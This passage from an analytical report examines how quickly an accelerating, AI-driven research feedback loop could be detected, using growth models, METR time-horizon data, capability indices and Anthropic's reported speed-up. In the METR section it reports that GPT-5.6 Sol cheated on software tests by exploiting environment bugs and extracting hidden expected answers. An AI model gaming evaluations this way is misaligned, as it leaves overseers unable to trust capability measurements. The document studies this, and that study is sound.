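Even a small share of lasting shocks removes much of the advantage. After a few models, the evidence stops growing with the cube of time and instead grows at a steady rate set by the lasting shocks alone.

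In principle, an observer can estimate the share from the correlation between successive gains, which is −0.5 if all the noise is measurement error and zero if all shocks last. But an estimate of this correlation from twelve gains has a standard error of about 0.3, so the two extremes are less than two standard errors apart, and it is practically impossible to distinguish a share of 25% from one of 50%. An observer today therefore can't tell from the record scores alone whether a doubling would take five months to confirm or more than a year. Running the same model on fresh sets of benchmarks would help by measuring the part of the noise that fades.

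## How far a self-reinforcing acceleration has gone when a test detects it

In most of the calculations so far, the pace of AI progress doubles once and then stays at the new level. A slow test delays detection, but the pace doesn't change during the wait. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, the pace keeps rising while the observer collects data, and much of the acceleration could happen during a few months of waiting.

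### The feedback equation

Chan and colleagues describe AI research with an equation that economists use for innovation in general. It ties the growth of software quality, A, to the amount of research labour, E:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Software quality covers both cheaper and more capable AI systems. The exponent λ measures how much progress rises when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, better software also means more research labour, because a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. If E grows in proportion to A, the equation becomes

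dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β and c a constant.

Whether growth speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Each doubling of research labour eventually produces r doublings of software quality, A, and each doubling of software quality doubles the research labour. If r is below 1, growth fades. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant. If r is above 1, the pace keeps rising and A reaches infinity on a finite date, called the blow-up.

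Chan and colleagues average Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The 90% intervals for r in the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the third interval rules out a loop that fades.

Nobody in this debate seems to expect infinite progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes the date when the equation reaches infinity as a sign that the equation must stop describing reality some time before then. In an earlier case, three scientists in 1960 fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date is now a month away and the population is still finite, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*.

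### What is left when the pace has doubled

The pace is the growth rate of software quality, g = (1/A) · dA/dt, which equals c · A^ε. Since A grows at the rate g, the pace itself grows at the rate εg. This gives dg/dt = εg², or equivalently

d(1/g)/dt = −ε

So the doubling time at the current pace shrinks by the same amount every month. Chan and colleagues put it at 4.5 months today, counting software improvements alone. With ε = 0.39 it loses 0.27 months, or about eight days, in each month that passes, and it reaches zero after 16.65 months. In general, with a starting pace g₀,

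T* = 1/(ε · g₀) and g(t) = g₀ / (1 − t/T*)

The second formula implies that the pace has doubled when half the time to the blow-up has passed, and quadrupled when three quarters have passed.

| Time since full automation | Pace | Software quality | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 16.65 months |
| 8.3 months | 2× | 6× | 8.3 months |
| 12.5 months | 4× | 35× | 4.2 months |
| 14.6 months | 8× | 207× | 2.1 months |
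| 15.0 months | 10× | 366× | 1.7 months |

Suppose an observer waits until the pace has doubled and then needs four months to confirm it, which is how long it takes to confirm a one-off doubling when all the noise is measurement error. Confirmation then comes 12.3 months after the acceleration starts, and 4.3 months before the pace becomes infinite in the model. By then the pace is nearly four times the old one, and software quality has risen about 32-fold, compared with 7-fold on the old trend.

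This result is sensitive to r. If β stays at 1.01 and r is 1.2, the blow-up comes after 32 months, and the same rule signals a year before it. If r is 1.9, the blow-up comes after seven months, before the rule signals. Both values of r lie within the range of central estimates that Ho and Whitfill found for the three subfields.

A pace that keeps rising also supplies evidence faster than a one-off doubling does. In the running example, suppose that the gain per record model starts at 2 points and rises in proportion to the pace of software progress. The eight gains after the onset would average 2.1, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0, 3.5, 4.3, 5.4 and 7.4 points. The first three are too small to register with a rule that looks for gains of 4 points. Leaving out chance variation, the evidence reaches the usual threshold of 4.3 units at these points:

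| Kind of noise | Signal | Time since onset | Pace by then | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error that fades | 5th record model | 8 months | 1.9× | 8.6 months |
| Shocks that stay in the level | 8th record model | 13 months | 4.4× | 3.8 months |

The measurement-error row also requires the observer to know the old trend line and the shape of the new curve. Both rows are also optimistic because part of the rise in capability scores comes from growing computing power, which a software loop does not speed up. The scores would therefore accelerate less than the software, and a test would detect the acceleration later.

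### Testing for a feedback loop idea by idea

The smooth curve leaves out the randomness of research, so Li and colleagues replace it with separate improvements, or "ideas", that arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies software quality by the same factor, 1 + h, and the average rate at which ideas arrive rises with software quality. Each idea therefore raises the arrival rate by a fixed proportion, which is a step of ℓ = ε · ln(1 + h) on a log scale.

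They then ask how many ideas an observer must see to tell this process from steady exponential progress, in which the arrival rate never changes. The observer records the waiting times between the first n ideas and decides once, with an error rate of at most α in either direction. For small ℓ, the smallest sufficient number is approximately

n* ≈ (12 · z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. At α = 5%, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19. The reasoning resembles the cube-root law for a steeper trend. After k ideas the log of the arrival rate lies kℓ above its old value, so that waiting time adds roughly (kℓ)²/2 units of evidence, and the sum over n waiting times grows with ℓ²n³.

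The expected time left then shrinks by a factor of e^(−ℓ) with each idea. Li and colleagues calculated the exact numbers for four sizes of idea, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months:

| Each idea improves software by | Ideas needed | Average time of the decision | Arrival rate by then | Share of expected time left | Time left (5%–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7× | 60% | 9.4–10.8 months |
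| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3× | 33% | 4.4–6.9 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 11× | 9% | 0.9–2.8 months |
| 900% (a factor of ten) | 5 | 24.9 months | 89× | 1% | 0.1–0.6 months |

If progress consists of many small improvements, their random timing averages out quickly, and most of the time remains when the observer decides that progress is accelerating. If it instead consists of ideas that each amount to a doubling, these arrive only once every few months at first. After nine of them, the expected time left is 1.7 months, down from 19 at the start, and the observer decides only after progress has sped up more than tenfold.

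It is unclear which row applies to AI, and Li and colleagues say that the size of an idea doesn't correspond directly to anything measurable. If each record model in the running example counts as an idea, then each idea is an improvement of about 28% (seven weeks at a 4.5-month doubling time). By the approximate formula, the test then needs about 15 models, which leaves less than a quarter of the expected time. A researcher inside a company, who sees hundreds of small changes to code and training, would be closer to the first row.

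### A favourable setting for the observer

Li and colleagues designed the experiment to be as easy as possible for the observer, who knows when the process started, the old arrival rate and exactly how steeply the rate would rise. The observer sees each idea as soon as it arrives and decides once, after a preset number of ideas.

Relaxing these conditions lengthens the wait. If the observer has to estimate the old rate from the same data, Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that the test needs about 1.6 times as many ideas. About 45% of the expected time would then remain with ideas of 1%, instead of 60%, and about 2% with doubling-sized ideas, instead of 9%. If nobody can say how steep the rise would be, no fixed number of ideas is enough, because a gentle enough rise is indistinguishable from none. The theorem also does not cover an unknown onset or repeating the test after every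 idea. CUSUM monitoring addresses both problems but lengthens the wait.

Counting ideas is difficult. Li and colleagues mention 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model wrote and OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. A day later the collection had shrunk to 719, after a sign error was found. A count of results can therefore change after publication, and it doesn't show how much each result contributes to further research.

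### Starting a response that takes a year

Even an observer who knows the loop is running cannot date the blow-up precisely. For doubling-sized ideas, it comes after 19 months on average, but the 5%–95% range runs from 9.7 to 31.9 months. Watching longer does not narrow this range in relative terms. Li and colleagues prove that, with the parameters known, the time left always has the same distribution when measured in current doubling times. It averages 4.2 doubling times and is at least 2.15 with 95% probability.

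A government that needs twelve months to put safeguards in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the blow-up has to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 12/2.15, or 5.6 months. In the calibration, the expected doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so this deadline has passed before the loop begins. A twelve-month response that started on the day of full automation would come too late in 14% of the simulated histories. The ideal test decides at the ninth doubling-sized idea, when the expected doubling time has fallen to about 12 days.

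Diverting AI labour away from capabilities research would lengthen these times. In the smooth version of the model, diverting a constant share of this labour delays the blow-up but does not prevent it. Diverting half the workforce would multiply the 16.65 months by about 2.6. Preventing the blow-up requires the diverted share to keep growing, reaching 47% when software quality is ten times today's level and 85% when it is a thousand times today's level. Li and colleagues add that even if the blow-up is prevented, research on overseeing AI systems may not keep up with their capabilities, and they construct an example in which it falls ever further behind.

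### Delays in the loop

The equation assumes that a better system starts work on its successor at once. In practice, a company has to train, test and deploy each system first. Li and colleagues account for this delay by making research labour depend on software quality a fixed time earlier. Any such delay, however short, removes the blow-up. The pace still rises, but in the long run it doubles at regular intervals rather than ever shorter ones.

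With r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, the pace doubles every 6.4 months. If an observer needs four months to confirm a doubling, the pace would rise to about 1.5 times the doubled level during the wait. With a delay of one month, the pace doubles every 2.1 months and would rise almost fourfold during the same wait. The acceleration has no end date, so the wait can't be measured as a share of the time left. It matters only relative to a particular level of capability, such as one that requires new safeguards.

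Ord reaches the same conclusion from the time each round of the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so infinite capability requires infinitely many rounds. These fit into a finite period only if the rounds shorten fast enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on add up to two years, so a blow-up is possible. If the rounds instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, their total length grows without limit, and a blow-up is impossible however much capability each round adds. Ord therefore considers faster-than-exponential growth without a blow-up the default outcome of a feedback loop, whereas in the standard equation all faster-than-exponential growth ends in a blow-up.

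At present, the generation time cannot be shorter than a training run, which lasts three months or more. Chan and colleagues think companies could get below this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given capability with less training. They do not know how much either would help, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can come arbitrarily close to zero.

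If rounds stay long while their gains increase, improvements arrive in larger lumps. Ord points out that society would then lose the chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability. The pace would rise more slowly than with instant deployment, but outside observers would have few data points from which to detect the rise.

### How long the acceleration would last

Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of progress would rise more than tenfold in the roughly 17 months after full automation, if r stayed at its central value and no other bottleneck appeared. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

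Uncertainty about r widens this forecast a great deal. For illustration, Li and colleagues turned the interval from 0.7 to 2.1 into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. When it does, the median time to the blow-up is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average time is infinite because r could be barely above 1, where the pace rises very slowly. Such a loop would leave ample time after detection, but it would also be the hardest to detect because it looks almost like steady growth.

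How far software can improve before it reaches a physical or practical ceiling is even less certain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes such a ceiling in its simulations. In an online discussion of the paper, one author said that the estimates for improvement beyond the efficiency of the human brain came from interviewing various people and then reviewing the results. The author conceded that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulated range and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

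A higher ceiling on software quality makes an acceleration much larger but only slightly longer. If the feedback equation held all the way up to the ceiling, software would take 15.5 months to reach a ceiling of a thousand times today's quality and 16.6 months to reach a ceiling of a million times.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

All these forecasts assume that the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without outside help. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that it could be, because feedback from AI systems doing the research could outweigh diminishing returns.

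Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, test whether a self-sustaining acceleration is already under way. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can speed up progress with no growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. The loop has three links. More capable AI systems add to research effort, research effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms make AI systems more capable. For each link, one can estimate how many percent the output changes when the input rises by 1%. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of these three figures exceeds 1.

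Measured with the ECI, acceleration is self-reinforcing if each additional point of capability raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from reported productivity gains among engineers that the figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. By this estimate, AI progress is not currently accelerating by itself, though they see ample evidence that the figure has been rising and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They describe the calculation as rough and the uncertainty in both the data and the model as vast. Chan and colleagues also write that current gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it. They rely on an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' work, so their statement is not independent evidence.

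The loop can be too weak now even if r is above 1. The estimates of r apply to full automation, when AI systems would supply all the research labour, whereas the 9% applies to a period in which people still direct the work and do part of it. The loop could therefore strengthen as automation proceeds, as long as nothing else holds it back.

Computing power is the most disputed obstacle. Chan and colleagues report that a software-driven explosion would not be possible if research experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do. Existing estimates of r come from years in which compute grew quickly, so they may credit software with gains that came from more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower. But most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, which pushes them down.

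If more capable systems earn a company more money and it uses the money to buy more chips, progress can accelerate even when the software loop alone is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "growth spurt", an acceleration that begins and then stalls. Suppose two sets of algorithms each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI systems can improve only one of them. However good that set becomes, the other still needs as much compute as before, so total efficiency can at most double. That equals about four and a half months of software progress at today's pace. The researchers think such spurts are likely, since AI systems will probably help more with some parts of model training than with others, perhaps most where results are easy to check.

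A temporary acceleration and the start of a lasting feedback loop would look alike in the first few scores. In the running example, the signal takes eight to thirteen months to appear, so an observer who waits for it might confirm an acceleration that has already ended.

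## Public capability scores and economic statistics: what they registered, and when

The 2024 speed-up is the only acceleration in AI capabilities that public data show clearly, so it can be used to check the delays calculated so far. Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Its data include a model released on 17 December 2025, and Aigazine had reported the result by 25 December, so the finding appeared more than 20 months after the speed-up began.

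Part of that delay arose because Ho and colleagues published the method behind the index only in 2025, so nobody could have monitored this series during 2024. But an observer who had the index at the time would also have struggled to confirm a faster pace, because the estimate of the old pace rests on just six record scores, four of them from December 2021 to March 2022. A straight line fitted to the six scores rises about 9 points a year, and the scores typically lie about 5 points off it. Extended to December 2024, the line predicts a score of about 137 for OpenAI's o1, with a standard error of about 8 points. o1 scored 142, within one standard error of the prediction.

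The evidence for a bend built up afterwards, as the records from April 2024 onwards followed a steeper line, typically within 2 points of it. By December 2025 there were eleven such records, and Epoch AI put the Bayes factor in favour of a bend at 5.7. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two models, roughly like the likelihood ratio in Wald's test, where an observer with a 5% false alarm rate would wait for a ratio of 20. A more lenient criterion put the ratio in favour of a bend at 13.5. Epoch AI considers the bend fairly robust, but 20 months of data had not quite confirmed it by the standard used here.

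Some critics doubt that a slope on this index means much. *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increment as the step from 115 to 130. Modelling assumptions set the size of a point, so a bend could partly reflect the scale. Epoch AI found that the time horizon, which is measured in human working time, also bent upwards, by 40% in October 2024. This makes it less likely that the scale alone explains the bend, although both measures rely heavily on programming.

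### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI returned to the question and compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the time horizon, WeirdML and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. The slowest curve was a single straight line. Others allowed separate lines for reasoning models, or one bend. Four were smooth curves that steepened over time, and the last was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date, as the feedback equation does.

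The next test compared the curves' forecasts. For the ECI, Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation: it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024, forecast the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the exercise. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. A curve that bends only to follow past noise does badly on this test because it forecasts poorly.

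The pair of separate lines forecast best on every measure except WeirdML. The conclusions held under all four ways Epoch AI prepared the data, one of which fills in values between records so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. But several of the curves with a rising pace forecast nearly as well on individual measures, so the study doesn't settle whether progress moved once to a steeper line or is still speeding up.

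Cross-validation ranks curves but does not give a false alarm rate. Epoch AI checked how stable each ranking was by leaving out observations, and describes this check as approximate rather than a formal statistical test.

A single straight line forecast WeirdML scores best, but that benchmark had little chance of showing a break. Its scores reach back only about a year before the first reasoning models, and the forecasts could not start until January 2025, four months after those models came out. The two-line curve had to estimate its second line from those four months. The cube-root formula shows how much a short record delays confirmation. Suppose the slope rises by 7 points a year, as the ECI's did in 2024, and all the noise is measurement error of the size assumed in the running example. Confirming the change then takes about six months if the old line is known, but 13 months if the observer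 has to estimate it from one year of scores.

### Reasoning models or automated research

AI systems probably did not cause the speed-up of 2024 by doing research. In April of that year, the best models in Epoch AI's data had time horizons under ten minutes, so they could do very little research on their own. The gains were concentrated in fields where reinforcement learning works well. In Epoch AI's September 2026 fit, non-reasoning models improved less than half as fast as reasoning models, although automated research should have sped up progress in both.

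The timing fits this account less well. The estimated break came five months before the first reasoning models were released, and its 90% interval also ends before their release. The fitting method may explain this. A bent line can't jump, so it has to start climbing early to reach the higher scores that came with o1.

The best score among models without reasoning rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, and then by 11.1 points in the following year. These figures depend on single scores with intervals up to 9 points wide, but they suggest that something besides reasoning contributed to the faster gains. Larger training runs or better training methods are more plausible causes than research by models with ten-minute horizons.

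The speed-up may not last if reinforcement learning caused it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that companies can expand this kind of training quickly only while it uses a small share of their computing power. The post predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026 show neither such a slowdown nor any further acceleration. Claude Fable 5, which set the latest record, scored half a point above the trend line when it came out in June. By September the line had risen 2.7 points above that score, which is normal between records.

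A new acceleration could go unnoticed in these data for months. The top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record is 5 points above the trend in June 2026 and over 6 points above it by the end of the year. If the pace had doubled on 9 June, a record exactly on the new trend would have stayed inside the interval until mid-November, five months later. Even with no acceleration, about one record in twenty should land above the interval.

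### METR's estimates of the doubling time

The first public hint of the speed-up came from the time horizon. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* noted that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* gives the suggested faster pace as one doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in this series to October 2024, about five months before the paper.

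A firmer estimate took another ten months. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and tested 14 models again.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both suites show a faster pace in recent years, but some of the difference between them comes from the tasks. Moving to the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This steepened the trend line, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. An observer who changed suites during monitoring could mistake the steeper line for the onset of an acceleration.

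Publication adds a further delay. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The update log shows that Claude Opus 4.6 was added 15 days after its release, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro took eleven weeks. METR has limited staff and skips some models, so a model's absence is not evidence about its ability. In the running example, an eleven-week delay is longer than the typical gap between two record models.

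### A test suite that runs out of long tasks

To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths:

success(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The data determine h well only if the suite contains tasks the model mostly fails. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data no longer set an upper limit on h.

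In February, METR (2026) called even its enlarged suite nearly saturated. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, two months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2. After a correction in March, the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. At one doubling every 89 days, that interval covers about eleven months of progress. According to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), Joel Becker of METR said the staff were "increasingly nervous" about their measurements, though he believed that progress was accelerating.

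Small choices in the analysis also changed the result. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent horizons by up to 25%, then recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 under different assumptions.

| Analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12 hours |
| Without the tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |

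The horizon in the last row is shorter, even though the model is credited with more successes, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer. The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four.

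On 8 May, METR added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR therefore reported only a lower bound of 16 hours for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.

A reading of "at least 16 hours" can't distinguish a steady trend from an acceleration. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every 89 days would bring the time horizon to about 110 hours by late November, and doubling twice as fast would bring it to about 1,100 hours. The longest task in the suite takes less than 30 hours, so both would appear as "at least 16 hours".

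Cheating made time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment, for example by extracting the hidden expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how it counted those attempts, and considered neither figure reliable. By September, METR (2026) was testing Claude Opus 5.5 on five selected tasks. Such a test can show what one model can do, but it doesn't extend the series of estimates needed to detect a change in pace.

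METR published a new task suite on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in the full title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, which is not by itself an acceleration.

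Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. This matters for attribution, because a feedback loop would eventually need AI systems that can choose which experiments are worth running, and a high score on checkable programming tasks doesn't establish that ability.

The time horizon could not have shown a further speed-up for more than six months, between the notice in May and the new suite in November. The new tasks also create a break in the series. If they change the estimated pace as much as the January update did, analysts will need several models measured on both suites to separate the effect of the tasks from a real change in pace.

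### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

Economic statistics register AI progress later than capability scores do, because companies first have to adopt the new systems. In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of indicators that includes the Takeoff Tracker, which is designed to detect signs that AI is causing explosive economic growth. The tracker builds on a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who proposed six signs of an approaching "economic singularity" and concluded that it was not near.

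Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* grades twelve indicators. The researchers fit a straight trend to each one, typically from 1997 to 2019, and model how deviations from the trend persist. They then simulate many paths after 2019 in which nothing unusual happens, holding the trend flat at its 2010 level. They grade each indicator by where its average over the latest year of data falls among the simulated averages for the same period.

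| Grade | Position in the simulated range | Indicators, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 95th percentile or higher | Share of income going to capital; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild evidence | 80th to 95th percentile | Computing and other information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
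| Neutral | 20th to 80th percentile | Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity (output not explained by labour or capital); real interest rates; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy consumption |
| Contradictory | 20th percentile or lower | None |

The researchers saw no decisive evidence of a takeoff. In July, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* also found no decisive evidence of the phenomenon, which it called "transformation."

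The two strong grades are weaker evidence of an acceleration than they sound. The lab notes that both indicators continue their historical upward trends. Because the simulations hold the trend flat after 2010, an indicator can earn a strong grade by rising at its old pace for long enough. The lab chose this design because it regards a persistent trend as evidence in itself, but a strong grade therefore doesn't imply a change in growth rate. The grades also account for chance in each indicator separately, not across all twelve. If the twelve were independent and nothing had changed, two or more would still earn a strong grade about 12% of the time.

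The one-year average reduces noise but delays the signal. If productivity growth rose suddenly, the average would show only a quarter of the rise after three months and half after six. The official figures also lag. As Becker said in February, they describe the situation some months earlier, and much of the recent progress in software engineering was newer than that.

Kahn and Rich's figure for the standard deviation of quarterly productivity growth is 3.9 points at an annual rate. If quarters are independent, a one-year average has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Growth would then have to rise by about 1.6 points and stay there for a year to reach the tracker's mild grade on average, and by 3.2 points to reach the strong one. Productivity growth has probably been steadier since 1997, which would lower both thresholds. With Kahn and Rich's figure, a repeat of the 1.5-point rise of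 the 1990s would on average still count as neutral a year after it began.

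## The speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025, and when it was confirmed

Progress at Anthropic apparently sped up while the public index stayed on its straight-line trend through 2026. METR eventually dated the change to October 2025. Over the following thirteen months, Anthropic, METR and several outside commentators each judged whether Anthropic was speeding up, and they reached different answers from different data. Their judgments are the closest thing to a real-time test of the delays calculated so far. Anthropic's models were also doing a growing share of its research, so this is a possible case of an AI-driven acceleration.

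### February: a survey and saturated tests

In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of this case relied on evidence outsiders could not see: internal test suites for AI research, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey.

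METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's most important objection for detection was that Anthropic had overlooked a possible intermediate stage, in which AI speeds up research substantially before it can take over the work completely.

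*wunan's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, relayed complaints about an Anthropic system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. All the card's evaluations of AI research ability were close to saturation, so they had little room left to register a change. Heavy users at the company gave a median estimate that AI had doubled their output and a mean estimate that it had more than tripled it. Commenters suspected that these figures were inflated.

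### Spring: one model far above the trend

The debate in the spring was about a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of the ECI. The AECI uses Epoch AI's method and adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, for about 300 models. AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores because few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

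Measured this way, Mythos looked like a break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by Forecasting AI Futures, puts the gain over two months at more than eight months of progress in its title but at half a year in its text. In the running example, half a year of progress is a gain of about 7.4 points. That would raise the CUSUM total by 2.2, about half the threshold of 4.3. One model could therefore not confirm an acceleration, and a gain of this kind can be a one-time jump, as it was with o1 in 2024.

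In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared two charts. Mythos was on the trend in a chart by the technology writer Ramez Naam, but on Anthropic's index it appeared to represent six months of progress in only 2.2 months. A reader replied under Todd's post that both charts used the same scores. Naam had converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale to compare them with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos was therefore far above Anthropic's own trend but close to the industry's. The same difference appeared again in November.

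Todd's revenue figures can mislead in a similar way. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

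Reports from Anthropic's employees were also hard to interpret. Anthropic had cited a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, and that if it were, powerful AI should be expected much sooner.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that the amount of code each engineer contributed was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started to run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The figures still show a change in an input to research, and that change began before the break that METR later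 found in the models' scores.

### August and September: just below a factor of two

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported on 14 August that Anthropic had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

A private version of the same report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR later calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic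 risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic thus had an estimate of nearly two about ten months after the onset, and the public learned of it three months later.

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card was 1.7.

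Naam reached the opposite conclusion that month. In his essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He saw no acceleration in public capability scores either, since Epoch AI's record scores were still rising by 14 points a year. Even thezvi, who thought the acceleration obvious, conceded that, judging by public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Both Naam and Anthropic could be right, because his evidence was about OpenAI and the industry, while Anthropic's estimates were about Anthropic itself.

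### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the first estimate by outsiders with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

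In its main measurement, METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The later trend on METR's chart rises 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which puts the earlier trend at about 15. These figures almost match those in the running example, though AECI and ECI points are different units.

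On a log scale, the estimate is about four standard errors above a factor of 1 (no change). That would also pass the threshold of 3.1 from the dispute over global warming, which is stricter because it allows for searching the data for the date of the break.

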